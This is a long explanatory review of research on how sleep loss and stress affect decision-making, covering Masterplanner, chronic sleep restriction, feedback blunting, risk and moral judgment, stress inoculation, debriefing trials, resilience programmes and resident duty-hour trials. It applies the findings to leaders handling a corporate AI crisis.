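By the end of the 1990s researchers had plenty of evidence that tired people become slow and inattentive, but no good explanation of why they sometimes make disastrous decisions. In their review, Yvonne Harrison and James Horne proposed that whether a person could solve a task by applying known rules mattered more than the distinctions earlier researchers had drawn between simple and complex tasks, or dull and interesting ones. Tired people could often apply known rules, but they had trouble with unexpected events, new ideas, distractions, changes of plan and clear communication, even when a task was interesting and took less than ten minutes.

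Their main evidence came from a business game called Masterplanner, designed for training managers. Players promote a product in a market that gradually fills up, so tactics that worked early on stop working. They play in one-hour sessions, each of which begins with the results of their last decisions. After 36 hours without sleep, players went bankrupt or nearly so, while rested players were still doing well. The tired players kept returning to decisions that had succeeded before and put more effort into things that made no difference. On a separate test of critical reasoning, they understood long, complicated texts as well as ever, so they could take in the facts of their situation even though they couldn't use them to form a new plan.

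Other studies in the review had similar results. Military personnel who stayed awake for two nights coped with logic problems but produced far fewer new ideas. Trainee anaesthetists who had slept for no more than half an hour on call could still solve complex problems with a single right answer, but their innovative thinking and verbal fluency suffered. In experiments by Mark Blagrove and others, sleep-deprived people were more easily influenced by leading remarks and more willing to change their account of an event they had witnessed, especially after someone criticised their first version. If an investigator presses an exhausted engineer about what happened on the first night, the engineer may therefore give an answer the investigator suggested.

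Harrison and Horne attributed the pattern to the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that supports planning and flexible thinking. Brain scans had shown that a night awake especially affects this region. The findings fit this explanation but do not depend on it. A bigger weakness is that a game like Masterplanner has no obvious score. Harrison and Horne admitted that researchers struggle to find suitable measures for such tasks, and researchers cannot tell from a bankruptcy which step in the player's thinking failed.

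### What two weeks of six-hour nights do

Nearly all this evidence came from people who had missed whole nights. Before 2003, experts disagreed about whether weeks of short nights, the likelier problem in a long crisis, did any harm. Some studies of people sleeping four to six hours a night had found hardly any effect. Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues (2003) observed in *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* that the volunteers in those studies had not stayed in a laboratory, so they could have slept more or drunk coffee without the researchers knowing.

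Van Dongen and his colleagues controlled both. Soon's *What Do Two Weeks of Six-Hour Nights Do to Performance?*, a 2026 summary of the experiment, reports that 35 of the 48 healthy adults were randomly assigned to four, six or eight hours in bed a night for 14 nights in the laboratory. The other 13 went three nights without sleep. Throughout, the researchers tested how often people failed to respond to a signal in time (a lapse) and how well they could briefly hold and use information.

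The eight-hour group showed no reliable decline. The six-hour group got worse over the two weeks, and by the end had as many lapses and as poor a working memory as people who had missed a whole night of sleep. Across the two short-sleeping groups, the impairment was equivalent to that from up to two nights without sleep.

One number tied the four groups together. Every hour that people spent awake beyond about 15.84 hours a day added to their lapses, whether they accumulated those hours in one stretch or a little at a time. If T is the number of hours a person sleeps each night, the excess after n days is roughly

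n × (24 − T − 15.84) = n × (8.16 − T) hours.

With eight hours of sleep a night, the excess after two weeks is only about two hours. With six hours, it grows by 2.16 hours a day, reaching 15 hours after one week and 30 after two, the same excess as staying awake for 46 hours straight. The formula is rough, because people do not sleep for all the time they spend in bed, and it somewhat overstates the harm that the tests found in the six-hour group. But it shows why the loss is so easy to miss, since a person who sleeps six hours a night does not lose anything close to a full night's sleep on any single day.

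The volunteers' ratings of their own sleepiness changed far less than their performance, and Van Dongen and colleagues concluded that they were largely unaware of getting worse. One plausible reason is that people compare today with yesterday and forget how they felt two weeks ago. Another may be that people feel better just after a break. The Toronto students rated themselves as less tired, less sleepy and in a better mood just after a short break than in the middle of work, and the gap was widest on the second day. A chief executive may sincerely tell a colleague over coffee that they are all right to carry on, and be wrong.

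Later experiments by several groups found the same build-up, which was faster with four hours than with six. *Dynamics of recovery sleep from chronic sleep restriction* describes an experiment in which people spent five nights with four hours in bed, then had one recovery night of up to ten hours. The longer the recovery night, the better they could stay awake and the more mental work they could do, but their attention, mood and sleepiness did not recover in the same way.

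This is among the best-supported findings in the field, but it concerns alertness and short-term memory, and detecting a signal is a different skill from noticing that a plan is failing. Dijk reports that both kinds of sleep loss harm alertness and attention more than working memory, so one can't assume that all mental abilities decline at the same rate.

### When the right answer changes

Twelve years later, Whitney and colleagues at Washington State University isolated the step that might have failed in Masterplanner (*Feedback Blunting*, 2015). They studied 26 healthy adults aged 22 to 40 who lived in a laboratory for six days and nights. Half, chosen at random, went without sleep for 62 hours. All 26 took the tests when rested, again after one group had missed two nights of sleep, and once more after two nights of recovery.

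The main test was a game in which players had less than a second to decide whether to respond to each number. They were supposed to respond to "go" numbers and ignore "no go" numbers, but nobody told them which were which. They had to learn from the results, winning pretend money for responding to go numbers and losing some for mistakes. The researchers then swapped the two sets without warning.

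Rested players caught on within 8 to 16 numbers. After 40 numbers, the sleep-deprived players were still getting almost none right, according to Ferguson in *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis*, the university's account of the study.

Skin conducts electricity better when an emotional reaction makes a person sweat, so the researchers also measured small changes in the players' skin conductance. Sleep-deprived players reacted less to winning and losing. Whitney and colleagues called this weakened response to the outcomes of one's choices "feedback blunting". In their account, a tired person may notice a mistake but react too weakly to change the next choice, or may fail to connect the mistake with the choice that caused it.

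Dozing off at the wrong moments and forgetting the rules seemed less likely explanations. The sleep-deprived group did have lapses of attention, but not enough to account for its failure. On a separate test of working memory, it did not differ significantly from the rested group. But with 13 people in each group, that test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was very large, about 1.1 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a moderate loss of working memory.

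The sleep-deprived players also had more difficulty learning the numbers before the swap. Part of their apparent inability to change course may therefore be an inability to learn anything new from results. Either problem would keep a leader repeating an unsuccessful move.

The larger doubt, a familiar one, is whether findings from split-second laboratory choices apply to decisions in a company. A company has meeting minutes, logs and colleagues who object, and any of these can draw a leader's attention to a failure that no longer makes an emotional impression. The experiment gives good reason to think that tired people learn badly from rapid feedback, but it is still a hypothesis that the same problem affects slow decisions by committees.

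Several later studies support part of the idea. *Sleep deprivation alters utilization of negative feedback in risky decision-making* reports that people used negative feedback less well after as little as eight hours of deprivation, but suggests that poor attention may be partly responsible. *Temporary amnesia from sleep loss* compares the problem to amnesia, in which people can often reason well but have trouble connecting a choice to its outcome. In *Image discrimination reversal learning is impaired by sleep deprivation in rats*, Strobel, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) found that sleep-deprived rats also struggled when the correct picture changed, and asked whether the rats were rigid or just tired. These researchers also work at Washington State, so their study is not a fully independent check.

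Short nights may have a slightly different effect from no sleep at all. *Sleep restriction increases reward sensitivity during sequential updating* describes people who, after a period of restricted sleep, chased immediate rewards and made less effort to combine results over several rounds. They still responded to good news. The paper suggests that this pattern is a selective form of feedback blunting. If so, an executive in the third week of a crisis might react normally to an encouraging test result but give too little weight to a run of disappointing ones.

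### Does tiredness make people reckless?

In 2011, a press report in The National, *Duke University indicates lack of sleep could have caused financial crisis*, described a study from Duke University and its partner medical school in Singapore. After one night without sleep, healthy volunteers shifted from guarding against losses to seeking bigger gains. Michael Chee, one of the researchers, warned that a person who takes sound risks after a normal night might not do so after a sleepless one. The headline linked the finding to the financial crisis, which Chee did not claim to have explained.

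Research from the same Singapore programme soon complicated the earlier findings. *Sleep deprivation alters choice strategy without altering uncertainty or loss aversion preferences* (Mullette-Gillman, Kurnianingsih and Liu, 2015) measured how much people disliked uncertainty and how much more losses mattered to them than gains. Neither changed after a night awake, but people relied on different information when they chose. Two people with the same appetite for risk can still reach different decisions if one looks mainly at the possible prize.

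In *Gender Differences in Sleep Deprivation Effects on Risk and Inequality Aversion*, Ferrara, Bottasso and colleagues (2015) tested 32 students when rested and after a night awake. They found that sleep loss affected aversion to risk and inequality differently in women and men.

*Fear/Anxiety and Sleep Deprivation Combine to Predict Courage* cites a review in which 25 of 32 studies linked sleep loss to riskier decisions. Such a count can overstate the evidence, because it gives a small, poorly controlled study the same weight as a large, careful one, and because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

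It also mixes two kinds of task. In many gambling experiments, people see the result of each bet before they place the next. In Harrison and Horne's own version, players drew 120 cards from four packs, some of which paid well but lost money in the long run. Rested players learned to avoid those packs, but sleep-deprived players kept drawing from them despite heavy losses and failed to adapt when the researchers secretly altered the packs after 80 cards. The sleep-deprived players may have wanted more risk, or they may equally have failed to learn that the packs were bad, which would be feedback blunting again.

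Experiments in which people don't see the result of one bet before placing the next can separate the two. *Framing effect, probability distortion, and gambling tendency without feedback* reports that two nights of restricted sleep did not change people's appetite for risk in such tasks, and that earlier studies of people kept awake for a whole night had usually found the same. One of those earlier studies found more risk-taking after prolonged sleep restriction, so the question is still open for prolonged restriction, the condition that matters most in a long crisis.

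The evidence therefore better supports the claim that tired people learn too little from losses than the claim that they like to gamble. A board that fears recklessness might watch for bold proposals and overlook a cautious leader who keeps extending a pause after the evidence no longer supports it, or who keeps applying the same repair though it has failed twice. Cortisol's effect on risk, described earlier, is a separate and equally unsettled question.

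### Moral judgment without sleep

Moral judgment requires people to notice what is at stake for others and to weigh conflicting duties. *Battlefield ethics training*, a paper on preparing soldiers for moral choices, reports that when William Killgore and his colleagues gave sleep-deprived people moral dilemmas, the participants took longer to decide but the quality of their decisions did not suffer. The paper cites other research in which people short of sleep were less able to recognise that a situation raised a moral issue. Laboratory dilemmas do not test this ability, because the researcher has already identified the issue.

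Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops’ Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010) describes a study by Olav Kjellevold Olsen and his colleagues that found a clearer change in 71 first-year officer cadets in the Norwegian forces. The cadets considered five dilemmas twice, once when rested and once after five nights of about two and a half hours' sleep. When tired, they relied more on rules and their training. They did not become more selfish, though the researchers had feared they would.

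The main measure was the P-score, the percentage of weight people give to general principles when explaining what should decide a dilemma. Another score measures the weight they give to existing rules and norms. The cadets' average P-score when rested was about 35. The highest scorers, at about 51, had the largest drop when tired, while low scorers hardly changed.

Chance may explain some of that last finding, which seems to suggest that a crisis would harm the best moral thinkers most. Anyone's score varies from day to day, so a group chosen for high scores on one day will include people who happened to do unusually well. Their average would fall on a second test even after a full night's sleep. The overall change among the cadets is therefore more convincing than the evidence about which cadets suffered most.

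*Moral decision-making at night and the impact of night work* (2024) provides a partial check on the cadet result. Its participants also gave less weight to principles and more to norms during night work than in the daytime, but the change was considerably smaller. Their schedule was mild compared with the cadets' five nights, and much closer to ordinary shift work. It is less clear whether relying on rules is a fault. When a rule fits the case, a tired leader who follows it may do better than one who improvises. The danger arises when an AI incident falls outside the written plan and a tired leader applies the nearest rule without noticing that it was meant for something else.

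In another study, rules also did not stop people from cheating more after a week of sleeping five to six hours a night, according to *Examining the Effects of Sleep Deprivation on Decision-Making*, a 2025 scoping review. The review found few studies of ethical decisions and urged caution. Like cheating in an experiment, concealing a safety problem from a regulator breaks a rule for advantage, but it also involves lawyers, colleagues and written records.

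### The people nobody tested

Research on doctors comes closer to expert work than most of these experiments, but much of it concerns trainees and has other flaws. Harrison and Horne note that many studies compared doctors after a night on call with the same doctors on a day off, when they were still recovering, which makes the harm look smaller than it is. In one study that did examine a demanding skill, sleep-deprived junior surgeons hesitated more and planned less well during an operation. This result doesn't show how a surgeon with thirty years' experience would have performed.

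Experience could help or hurt a sleep-deprived leader's judgment. A leader who has seen many crises may recognise a situation at once and not have to devise a new plan, and so would rely less on the abilities that sleep loss seems to harm most. In an unfamiliar kind of AI failure, however, the same leader might apply an old plan and be slow to abandon it. The studies here do not show which is more common, because none of them tested senior decision-makers on a changing problem while they were short of sleep.

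Vulnerability to sleep loss also seems to be a lasting trait, as Van Dongen, Baynard and Maislin (2004) reported in *Systematic Interindividual Differences in Neurobehavioral Impairment from Sleep Loss*. They cite an earlier experiment in which people stayed awake on two occasions and each person's feeling of vigor fell by almost the same amount both times, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.95. A chief executive who says "I have always managed on little sleep" may be right about how it feels, but the experiment with six-hour nights gives reason to doubt that the feeling is a good measure of performance.

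Such differences also make small experiments unreliable. In a study with 13 sleepless people, three who are unusually resistant or unusually vulnerable can make sleep loss look less or more harmful than it is. Averages can also mislead because sleep loss can change how people reach a decision without changing their overall score, as Mullette-Gillman and colleagues found. *The impact of sleep loss on decision making*, a review of the field's methods, criticises researchers for relying on overall scores for this reason.

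Schlitter, Beauchamps and colleagues (2026), in *Short sleep recovery partially restores decision-making alterations induced by total sleep deprivation*, report that a short sleep after a period with none only partly reverses the changes in decision-making. An executive who returned to work after a few hours of sleep would be in better condition than before, but colleagues would still have reason to check any decision that depended on abandoning an existing plan.

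## Stress training and counselling put to the test, from 1983

An organisation that can't guarantee its leaders enough sleep might try to prepare them for stress beforehand or limit the harm afterwards. By 1983 psychologists had proposed a method for each. That year Irving Janis, whose account of hurried decisions appears above, wrote that stress inoculation training "often works but sometimes does not" and asked for research on when it works. Jeffrey Mitchell, an American former firefighter and paramedic, proposed the same year that emergency crews hold a structured group talk soon after a shocking event. Both methods spread before anyone had tested them thoroughly.

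### Training people to expect stress

Psychologists developed stress inoculation training in the early 1970s to treat phobias. Trainees first learn how stress affects their bodies and thinking. They then learn and rehearse ways of coping, such as relaxing on cue, questioning an unhelpful thought or working through a problem in steps. Finally, they use these skills in increasingly realistic conditions, often through role-play or imagined scenes.

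Stress exposure training adapts the same three phases to work, and aims more to help people do a particular job well than to make them feel calmer. A company's crisis team might begin the third phase with a discussion, held during office hours, of a decision to halt AI training. The next exercise could add a deadline and contradictory reports, and a later one a call from a journalist.

In *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996) pooled 37 studies with 1,837 participants. They compared trained and untrained people on anxiety about a specific task, general anxiety at the time, and performance. The table gives the effects as correlations, where 0 means training made no difference. It also separates studies in which people imagined using their new skills from those in which they acted them out.

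| Outcome | Number of tests | Overall | Imagined practice | Acted-out practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety about the task | 19 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.27 |
| General anxiety at the time | 40 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Performance | 11 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Training had a respectable overall effect on performance. With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.30 equals a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, so the average trained person would do better than about 73% of untrained people. But training reduced anxiety more than it improved performance, and the kind of practice that most reduced anxiety about the task helped performance least. So a leader may finish a course feeling much better prepared but be only slightly better at the job.

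Extra sessions reduced anxiety further but made no detectable difference to performance. Performance improved more in smaller groups. Saunders and colleagues fitted a line to the results, which puts the expected effect at about 0.689 − 0.046 × the number of trainees, or roughly 0.5 for a group of four and zero for a group of fifteen. The line is a rough guide because it rests on only 11 tests, but it suggests that training a small crisis team together would work better than sending managers to a lecture.

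Only one of those 11 tests took place outside a laboratory. Many of the 37 studies treated anxiety about exams, speeches or mathematics, which is very different from running a company in a crisis. Practice that gradually becomes more stressful is the part of the method that most resembles a crisis exercise, but it had the least evidence. Very few of the studies used it, so Saunders and colleagues could not assess it.

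### Whether the skill carries over

No exercise can reproduce a future crisis exactly, so training is of little use if it only works against the stress that people practised with. Driskell, Johnston and Salas, in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?* (2001), taught people to cope with one kind of stress on one task, then changed the stress or the task. The training still helped in both cases. However, the stresses were noise and time pressure, which are much milder than a threat to one's company or career.

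Flying offers a more realistic test. McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress training improves performance during a stressful flight*, taught basic flying skills in a simulator to 30 people who had never flown. A randomly chosen group also received stress training, and flew better than the others when everyone later flew a real aircraft under stress. *Stress effects on transfer from virtual environment flight training* (2009), a thesis that McCauley supervised, reports similar gains in the simulator, along with weaker physical reactions to stress. Both results come from the same research group. The participants were beginners, so the results don't show what the training would add for an experienced pilot.

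A later meta-analysis, *Pressure Training for Performance Domains*, covered fields including sport and law enforcement. It found an average gain of 0.67 standard deviations with an outlier removed, and both novices and experienced people benefited. It advises instructors to add pressure to practice instead of relying on more practice. It also recommends that researchers measure performance in real situations and test how long the gains last, so a company can't assume that one exercise in January will still help its leaders in October.

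Trainers also have to decide how much stress is enough. Wisén, Larsson and colleagues (2022), in *Is conduct after capture training sufficiently stressful?*, used saliva cortisol and cognitive tests to judge this for a Swedish course that prepares soldiers for captivity. An ordinary tabletop exercise is unlikely to be nearly as stressful, and most company leaders would refuse to attend such a course.

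### Survival school and Hell Week

Military courses also show how much severe stress impairs soldiers selected for toughness. In *Stress-Induced Deficits in Working Memory and Visuo-Constructive Abilities in Special Operations Soldiers*, Morgan, Doran and colleagues (2006) had 184 soldiers in survival school copy a complicated line drawing and then redraw it from memory. They randomly assigned each soldier to take this test before, during or after the stressful part of the course. Soldiers tested before or after it performed normally, but those tested during it copied the drawing piece by piece, as if they had lost sight of the whole, and remembered it poorly.

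The soldiers who remembered least under stress tended to report more dissociation, a feeling of being detached from oneself or one's surroundings. *A systematic review of resilient performance in defence and security settings* describes a larger study of 335 survival trainees, in which observers scored each trainee's behaviour in mock captivity. Those who dissociated more tended to score worse. Trainees who thought dissociation helped them cope did no better than those who thought it hindered them, which is another reason not to rely on people's own reports of how well they are managing.

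A smaller experiment by Taverniers, Van Ruysseveldt and colleagues (2010), in *High-intensity stress elicits robust cortisol increases, and impairs working memory*, supports the same conclusion. Of 27 candidates for the Belgian Special Forces, 13 went through a mock prisoner-of-war exercise and then did worse on memory tests than the 14 who did not go through it.

Hell Week, the sixth week of the first main phase of US Navy SEAL training, adds exhaustion and severe sleep loss to the stress through round-the-clock exercises. More trainees drop out in that week than in any other, and about three quarters fail the whole programme. In *The Use of Caffeine to Enhance Cognitive Performance, Reaction Time, Vigilance*, Tharion, Shukitt-Hale and colleagues (1997) tested 68 trainees before Hell Week and again about 73 hours into it.

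On a test of watching for faint signals, the trainees' hit rate fell from 90% to 53%, and their false alarms nearly tripled. When they had to recognise a pattern they had just seen, they gave 16% fewer correct answers. They took 63% longer to learn a new sequence of key presses and made 23% more mistakes. Most of the men had taken caffeine, which helped on several of these tests, so the averages probably understate the harm to someone without it. The figures exclude trainees who had already dropped out.

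Experience offered little protection. *The fog of war* compares SEAL trainees, who had about three years of service, with officers in the Army's elite Rangers, who had about nine. Every mental function tested, including logical reasoning, got much worse in both groups during combat-like exercises. The paper describes the losses as greater than those typically caused by alcohol or sedatives.

None of these studies put untrained civilians through the same week, and civilians might have done even worse, so the results don't show that stress training fails. Cold, hunger and physical exertion also affected the soldiers, and most executives would face none of these. The studies do show that tough, carefully selected people still need rest. The soldiers Morgan and colleagues tested after the stress had ended performed normally. If that holds for other kinds of thinking, postponing a decision until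 the pressure drops could do more good than choosing a tougher person to make it.

Most of these tests measured memory, attention and speed. *Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* cautions that artillery operators and air traffic controllers may need different abilities, so researchers should choose tests to suit the job. None of the tasks in Hell Week resembles revising a public statement or deciding to restart training.

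### The group talk after a shock

Mitchell's proposal, critical incident stress debriefing, was for use after the shock. In its best-known form, a trained leader brings a crew together for up to about three hours, one to three days after the event. Members take turns describing what happened, what they first thought and what was worst for them. They then discuss any symptoms, and the leader explains common reactions to stress. Mitchell expected this to speed recovery and prevent lasting problems, including post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person keeps reliving a frightening event and avoids reminders of it.

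Fire services, hospitals, banks and armies adopted the idea, and many people who took part said it helped. But most people recover from a shock without any treatment, so nearly any session would seem to work if there were no comparison group.

In *Randomised controlled trial of psychological debriefing for victims of acute burn trauma* (1997), Jonathan Bisson and colleagues offered some burns patients a debriefing, alone or with a partner, and gave others none. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had PTSD, compared with 9% of the others. The debriefed group happened to have worse burns and more distress at the start, which probably explains part of the gap.

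A second trial made chance a less likely explanation. Richard Mayou, Anke Ehlers and Michael Hobbs followed people injured in road accidents for three years. Those who were very distressed at first tended to recover if they had not been debriefed, but many of those who had been debriefed were still suffering. The session may therefore have harmed the people who seemed to need it most. One possible reason is that describing the accident in detail within days keeps distress high when it would otherwise start to fade.

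In 2002 Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health treatments, released a review of 15 debriefing trials, written by Suzanna Rose and colleagues. The reviewers found no evidence that a single individual session prevented PTSD or reduced distress, and advised organisations to stop making debriefing compulsory. In 2018 NICE, Britain's health guidance body, went further and told clinicians not to offer psychologically focused debriefing to prevent or treat PTSD.

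Supporters of debriefing objected that these trials did not test what Mitchell had proposed. The patients were mostly accident and crime victims seen one at a time, whereas he had meant debriefing for crews who knew each other and had a job to return to. The objection is fair, and Amy Adler and colleagues partly answered it in 2008 by randomly assigning platoons of American peacekeepers in Kosovo to group debriefing, a stress management class, or neither. The debriefed soldiers recovered no faster than the others. Debriefing was more popular than the class and did not upset the soldiers. Among those who had experienced the most stress, debriefed soldiers had slightly fewer PTSD symptoms than those who took the class, but slightly more alcohol problems.

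The case against forcing individuals to relive a shock is therefore strong. For groups of colleagues, the evidence shows little benefit and no clear harm. None of this evidence applies to an ordinary review of what went wrong and what to do next, which has a different purpose and does not require anyone to describe their feelings.

### Peer support in place of debriefing

After these trials, clinicians moved towards practical help for everyone and treatment for the minority who stay unwell. Psychological first aid, a common form of early help, means making people safe, meeting their immediate needs and putting them in touch with family and services. Experts widely support it, but few good trials have tested it. There is much better evidence for trauma-focused cognitive behavioural therapy, given over several sessions to people who already have symptoms. The therapist helps them work through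 the memory and their beliefs about it.

Trauma Risk Management, or TRiM, is designed to find those people early. The Royal Marines developed it in the 1990s. Usually within a few days of a serious incident, a trained colleague who is not a clinician interviews each person affected and scores them on known signs of risk, such as self-blame or heavier drinking. Nobody has to share their worst memories with a group. The same colleague repeats the interview about a month later and encourages anyone whose score is still high to see a professional.

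In a trial of 12 Royal Navy warships, published in 2010, Neil Greenberg and colleagues tested TRiM. Crews on the ships that adopted it showed no significant improvement in mental health or in attitudes to people who seek help, though it did no harm. Other studies have linked TRiM to less sick leave or more help-seeking, but they did not assign it at random, and organisations that introduce such a scheme may also look after their staff better in other ways. TRiM is best regarded as a safe way to notice who is struggling. Nobody has shown that it prevents PTSD, and it is not presented as a way to improve decisions.

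### The US Army's resilience programme

In 2009 the US Army began Comprehensive Soldier Fitness, a programme to build mental resilience in more than a million soldiers before psychological problems developed. Martin Seligman and his colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania helped design it, drawing on a programme they had used mainly to prevent depression in schoolchildren. Soldiers filled in a questionnaire about their emotional and social strengths. Sergeants took a ten-day course, then taught their units skills such as questioning pessimistic thoughts.

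The Army started the programme everywhere without first running a randomised trial. In 2011 its researchers compared four brigades that had the new trainers with four that did not. The soldiers with trainers improved slightly more on parts of the questionnaire, and the researchers called this sound scientific evidence that the programme worked.

The psychologists Roy Eidelson and Stephen Soldz disputed that claim in 2012. They pointed out that the Army had not assigned brigades at random, that the gains were very small and that the evaluation had not measured PTSD, depression or suicidal behaviour, which the programme was meant to reduce. A later Army analysis found somewhat fewer diagnoses of mental illness and substance abuse among soldiers who had the trainers. In 2014 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, was still unconvinced that the programme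 made a meaningful difference.

The critics had the stronger argument about the evidence, although weak evidence of benefit does not prove the programme was useless. The Army could have settled much of the dispute cheaply by choosing at random which brigades received trainers first. Neither side had data on whether resilient soldiers made better decisions.

### Mindfulness and resilience courses

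Courses in resilience and mindfulness (practice in noticing the present moment without getting caught up in it) have since spread to many workplaces. Adam Vanhove and colleagues pooled 37 studies of workplace resilience programmes in *Can resilience be developed at work?* (2016). The average benefit to health, wellbeing and performance was about 0.2 standard deviations, and it fell to less than 0.1 in later follow-ups. A 2020 Cochrane review by Angela Kunzler and colleagues covered 44 trials, mostly among healthcare workers. People reported more resilience and less stress soon after training, but the reviewers had very low confidence in the results because many trials were small and participants knew whether they had been trained.

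Some military studies measured thinking as well as mood. Anthony Zanesco and colleagues (2019) gave mindfulness training to members of US special operations forces. Attention and working memory improved after a four-week course but not after a two-week one. *The Benefit of Mental Skills Training on Performance and Stress Response* compared two courses for Marines in demanding training, one in general mental skills and the other in mindfulness. 86% of the measures of thinking showed at least some improvement compared with the usual training. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because about half the measures would be expected to improve by chance even if the courses did nothing, and related measures tend to rise together.

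In the first round of testing, the Marines who received general mental skills training made small gains, though the gain in sustained attention was not statistically significant. Those who received mindfulness training had mixed results. A retired gunnery sergeant who had passed the same course taught the general skills, while an outsider taught mindfulness. The difference may therefore be due mostly to how much the Marines trusted each teacher, rather than to what was taught. Engineers and executives at a company could similarly distrust advice on pressure from someone who had never worked under it.

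Better attention would help a leader follow a long briefing, but it would not necessarily help them notice that a plan has failed. *Military tactical adaptive decision making during simulated military operational stress* is unusual in measuring how well soldiers adapt their decisions under stress. It links this ability to resilience, personality, aerobic fitness and mental functioning. These links can't show that a course in resilience would improve decisions, because fit, quick-thinking people may be more resilient to begin with.

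## Work limits, handovers and naps put to the test, from the 1990s

An organisation can also shorten shifts so that people lose less sleep. Hospitals have tested this more thoroughly than other employers, mostly on residents, the qualified doctors who spend several years training in a speciality. In 2003 the Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME), which sets the rules for training American residents, limited them to 80 hours a week and about 30 hours at a stretch. In 2011 it cut shifts for first-year residents, called interns, to 16 hours. It withdrew that limit in 2017 after a large trial of surgical trainees had found no harm from longer shifts.

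### A shorter week with an extra intern

Landrigan, Rothschild and colleagues (2004), in *Effect of Reducing Interns’ Work Hours on Serious Medical Errors*, compared two rotas in two intensive care units at a Boston hospital. On the usual rota, three interns each worked every third night, in shifts of up to 34 hours. On the new one, four interns shared the work, in scheduled shifts of up to about 16 hours. Every intern worked both rotas, one in each unit, with the pairing chosen at random. Physicians followed the interns day and night and recorded suspected errors. Two other physicians, who did not know which rota the intern was on, then judged each suspected error.

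Interns made 136.0 serious errors per 1,000 patient-days on the long shifts and 100.1 on the short ones. A patient-day is one patient in the unit for one day. The gap was widest for mistakes in diagnosis, at 18.6 against 3.3, though the lower figure is based on only three errors. Diagnosis is also the part of the interns' work most like a crisis leader's, because a doctor, like a leader, has to keep checking whether the first explanation still fits.

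The new rota reduced errors but did not clearly reduce injuries to patients. Across the two units, the rate of preventable injuries was 38.6 on the old rota and 38.5 on the new one. The trial was far too small to settle the question, since it had only an 11% chance of detecting a 25% difference in the injuries that interns caused.

The fourth intern matters for interpreting the result, because the extra person let the hospital cut each intern's week by a fifth without reducing the total hours. Three interns scheduled for about 79 hours a week supply 237 hours, and four scheduled for about 62 supply 248. Three interns on the shorter week would have supplied only 186 hours, and each would have had more patients to look after.

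### Two large trials that found no difference

Karl Bilimoria and colleagues published the FIRST trial in 2016. They randomly assigned nearly 120 surgical training programmes either to follow the ACGME's limits or to let residents work longer shifts with less time off between them, as long as they worked under 80 hours a week. In both groups, about 9% of patients died or had a serious complication.

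The two groups may have worked similar hours. *Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education Work Hour Requirements*, an October 2025 review by Lark, Airhart and colleagues, reports that residents used the extra freedom only once or twice a month. The ACGME commissioned the review, which did not go through the journal's usual peer review, and Bilimoria co-wrote it.

The iCOMPARE trial tested the same question in 63 internal medicine programmes in 2015 and 2016. According to BioLINCC's *Individualized Comparative Effectiveness of Models Optimizing Patient Safety and Resident Education (iCOMPARE)*, a US government archive's record of the trial, the researchers followed over 244,000 older patients through insurance claims. Physician's Weekly reports that deaths within 30 days went from 12.6% to 12.5% in the programmes with flexible hours, and from 12.7% to 12.2% in those with the standard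 limits. The researchers had decided beforehand to call flexible hours no worse if they could rule out a disadvantage of one percentage point, and they narrowly did so, with an upper limit of 0.93 percentage points.

In *Patient Safety under Flexible and Standard Duty-Hour Rules*, Landrigan and Czeisler (2019) called that margin unreasonable because errors cause only a fraction of deaths. If errors caused a quarter of deaths, which is more than even the highest estimates suggest, deaths from errors would have to rise by almost a third to push overall mortality from 12.5% to 13.5%. Landrigan and Czeisler had run the 2004 trial and were not neutral, but the arithmetic supports them. A death rate is a poor measure of tired doctors' mistakes, especially when colleagues catch many of them in time.

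The similar death rates are also weak evidence about how doctors' sleep loss affects patients, because interns on the two rotas slept for almost the same time. About 400 of them wore activity monitors for two weeks. Those on flexible hours averaged 6.85 hours of sleep a day and those on standard hours 7.03, a difference of 11 minutes. Emery reported that the interns on standard hours were still sharper on a short smartphone test of alertness.

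### When shorter shifts came with more errors

The researchers who had done most to promote shorter shifts later reported a surprising result. *Effect on Patient Safety of a Resident Physician Schedule without 24-Hour Shifts* (Landrigan, Rahman and colleagues, 2020) describes the ROSTERS trial, which ran in six children's intensive care units from 2013 to 2017. Each unit used long shifts for eight months and shifts of up to 16 hours for another eight, in random order, with four months to settle in before each period. Observers again followed residents around the clock.

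| Measure | With shifts of 24 hours or more | With shifts of 16 hours or less |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per week | 68.4 | 61.9 |
| Hours of sleep per week | 49.1 | 52.9 |
| Days with less than four hours' sleep | 25% | 9% |
| Patients per resident | 6.7 | 8.8 |
| Residents' serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 79.0 | 97.1 |
| All staff's serious errors per 1,000 patient-days | 131.5 | 181.3 |

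After adjusting for differences between hospitals and periods, the researchers put the rise in residents' errors at 53%. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, because the residents slept more and did better on alertness tests on the shorter shifts. More frequent handovers are a possible cause, but the number of patients handed over each evening rose at all six hospitals. Errors rose at only three, hardly changed at two, and fell by about three quarters at one.

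Workload fits the pattern better. In 2004 the hospital had added an intern, but in ROSTERS each hospital made its own arrangements, and the average resident had about 30% more patients. Errors rose at the three hospitals where residents had the most patients to begin with, and fell at the one where they had the fewest. Being well rested increases how many patients a resident can handle, or how many messages the overloaded executive can, but only up to a point.

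The statistical support for this explanation is shaky, though, because the result depends on how workload is measured. When the researchers adjusted for the exact number of patients per resident, shorter shifts were associated with 46% fewer errors. When they grouped workloads into four bands instead, shorter shifts were associated with 26% fewer errors, and with three bands, 32% more. Landrigan and colleagues themselves call the workload findings exploratory.

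Adding more studies has not settled whether shorter shifts protect patients. Daitch, Poran and Leibovici (2025), in *The impact of shortening shifts of physicians during their residency*, reviewed 108 studies and found 16% lower odds of death within 30 days where shifts lasted no more than 16 hours. But the randomised trials alone showed no benefit, and many of the other studies compared patients before and after a rule change, when care may have been improving for other reasons. The benefits for doctors look better supported. One study in the review linked the 2011 limits to 24% fewer car crashes among interns. Lark and colleagues also see reasonable agreement that working more than 80 hours a week is harmful, though they consider the safety of 24-hour shifts an open question.

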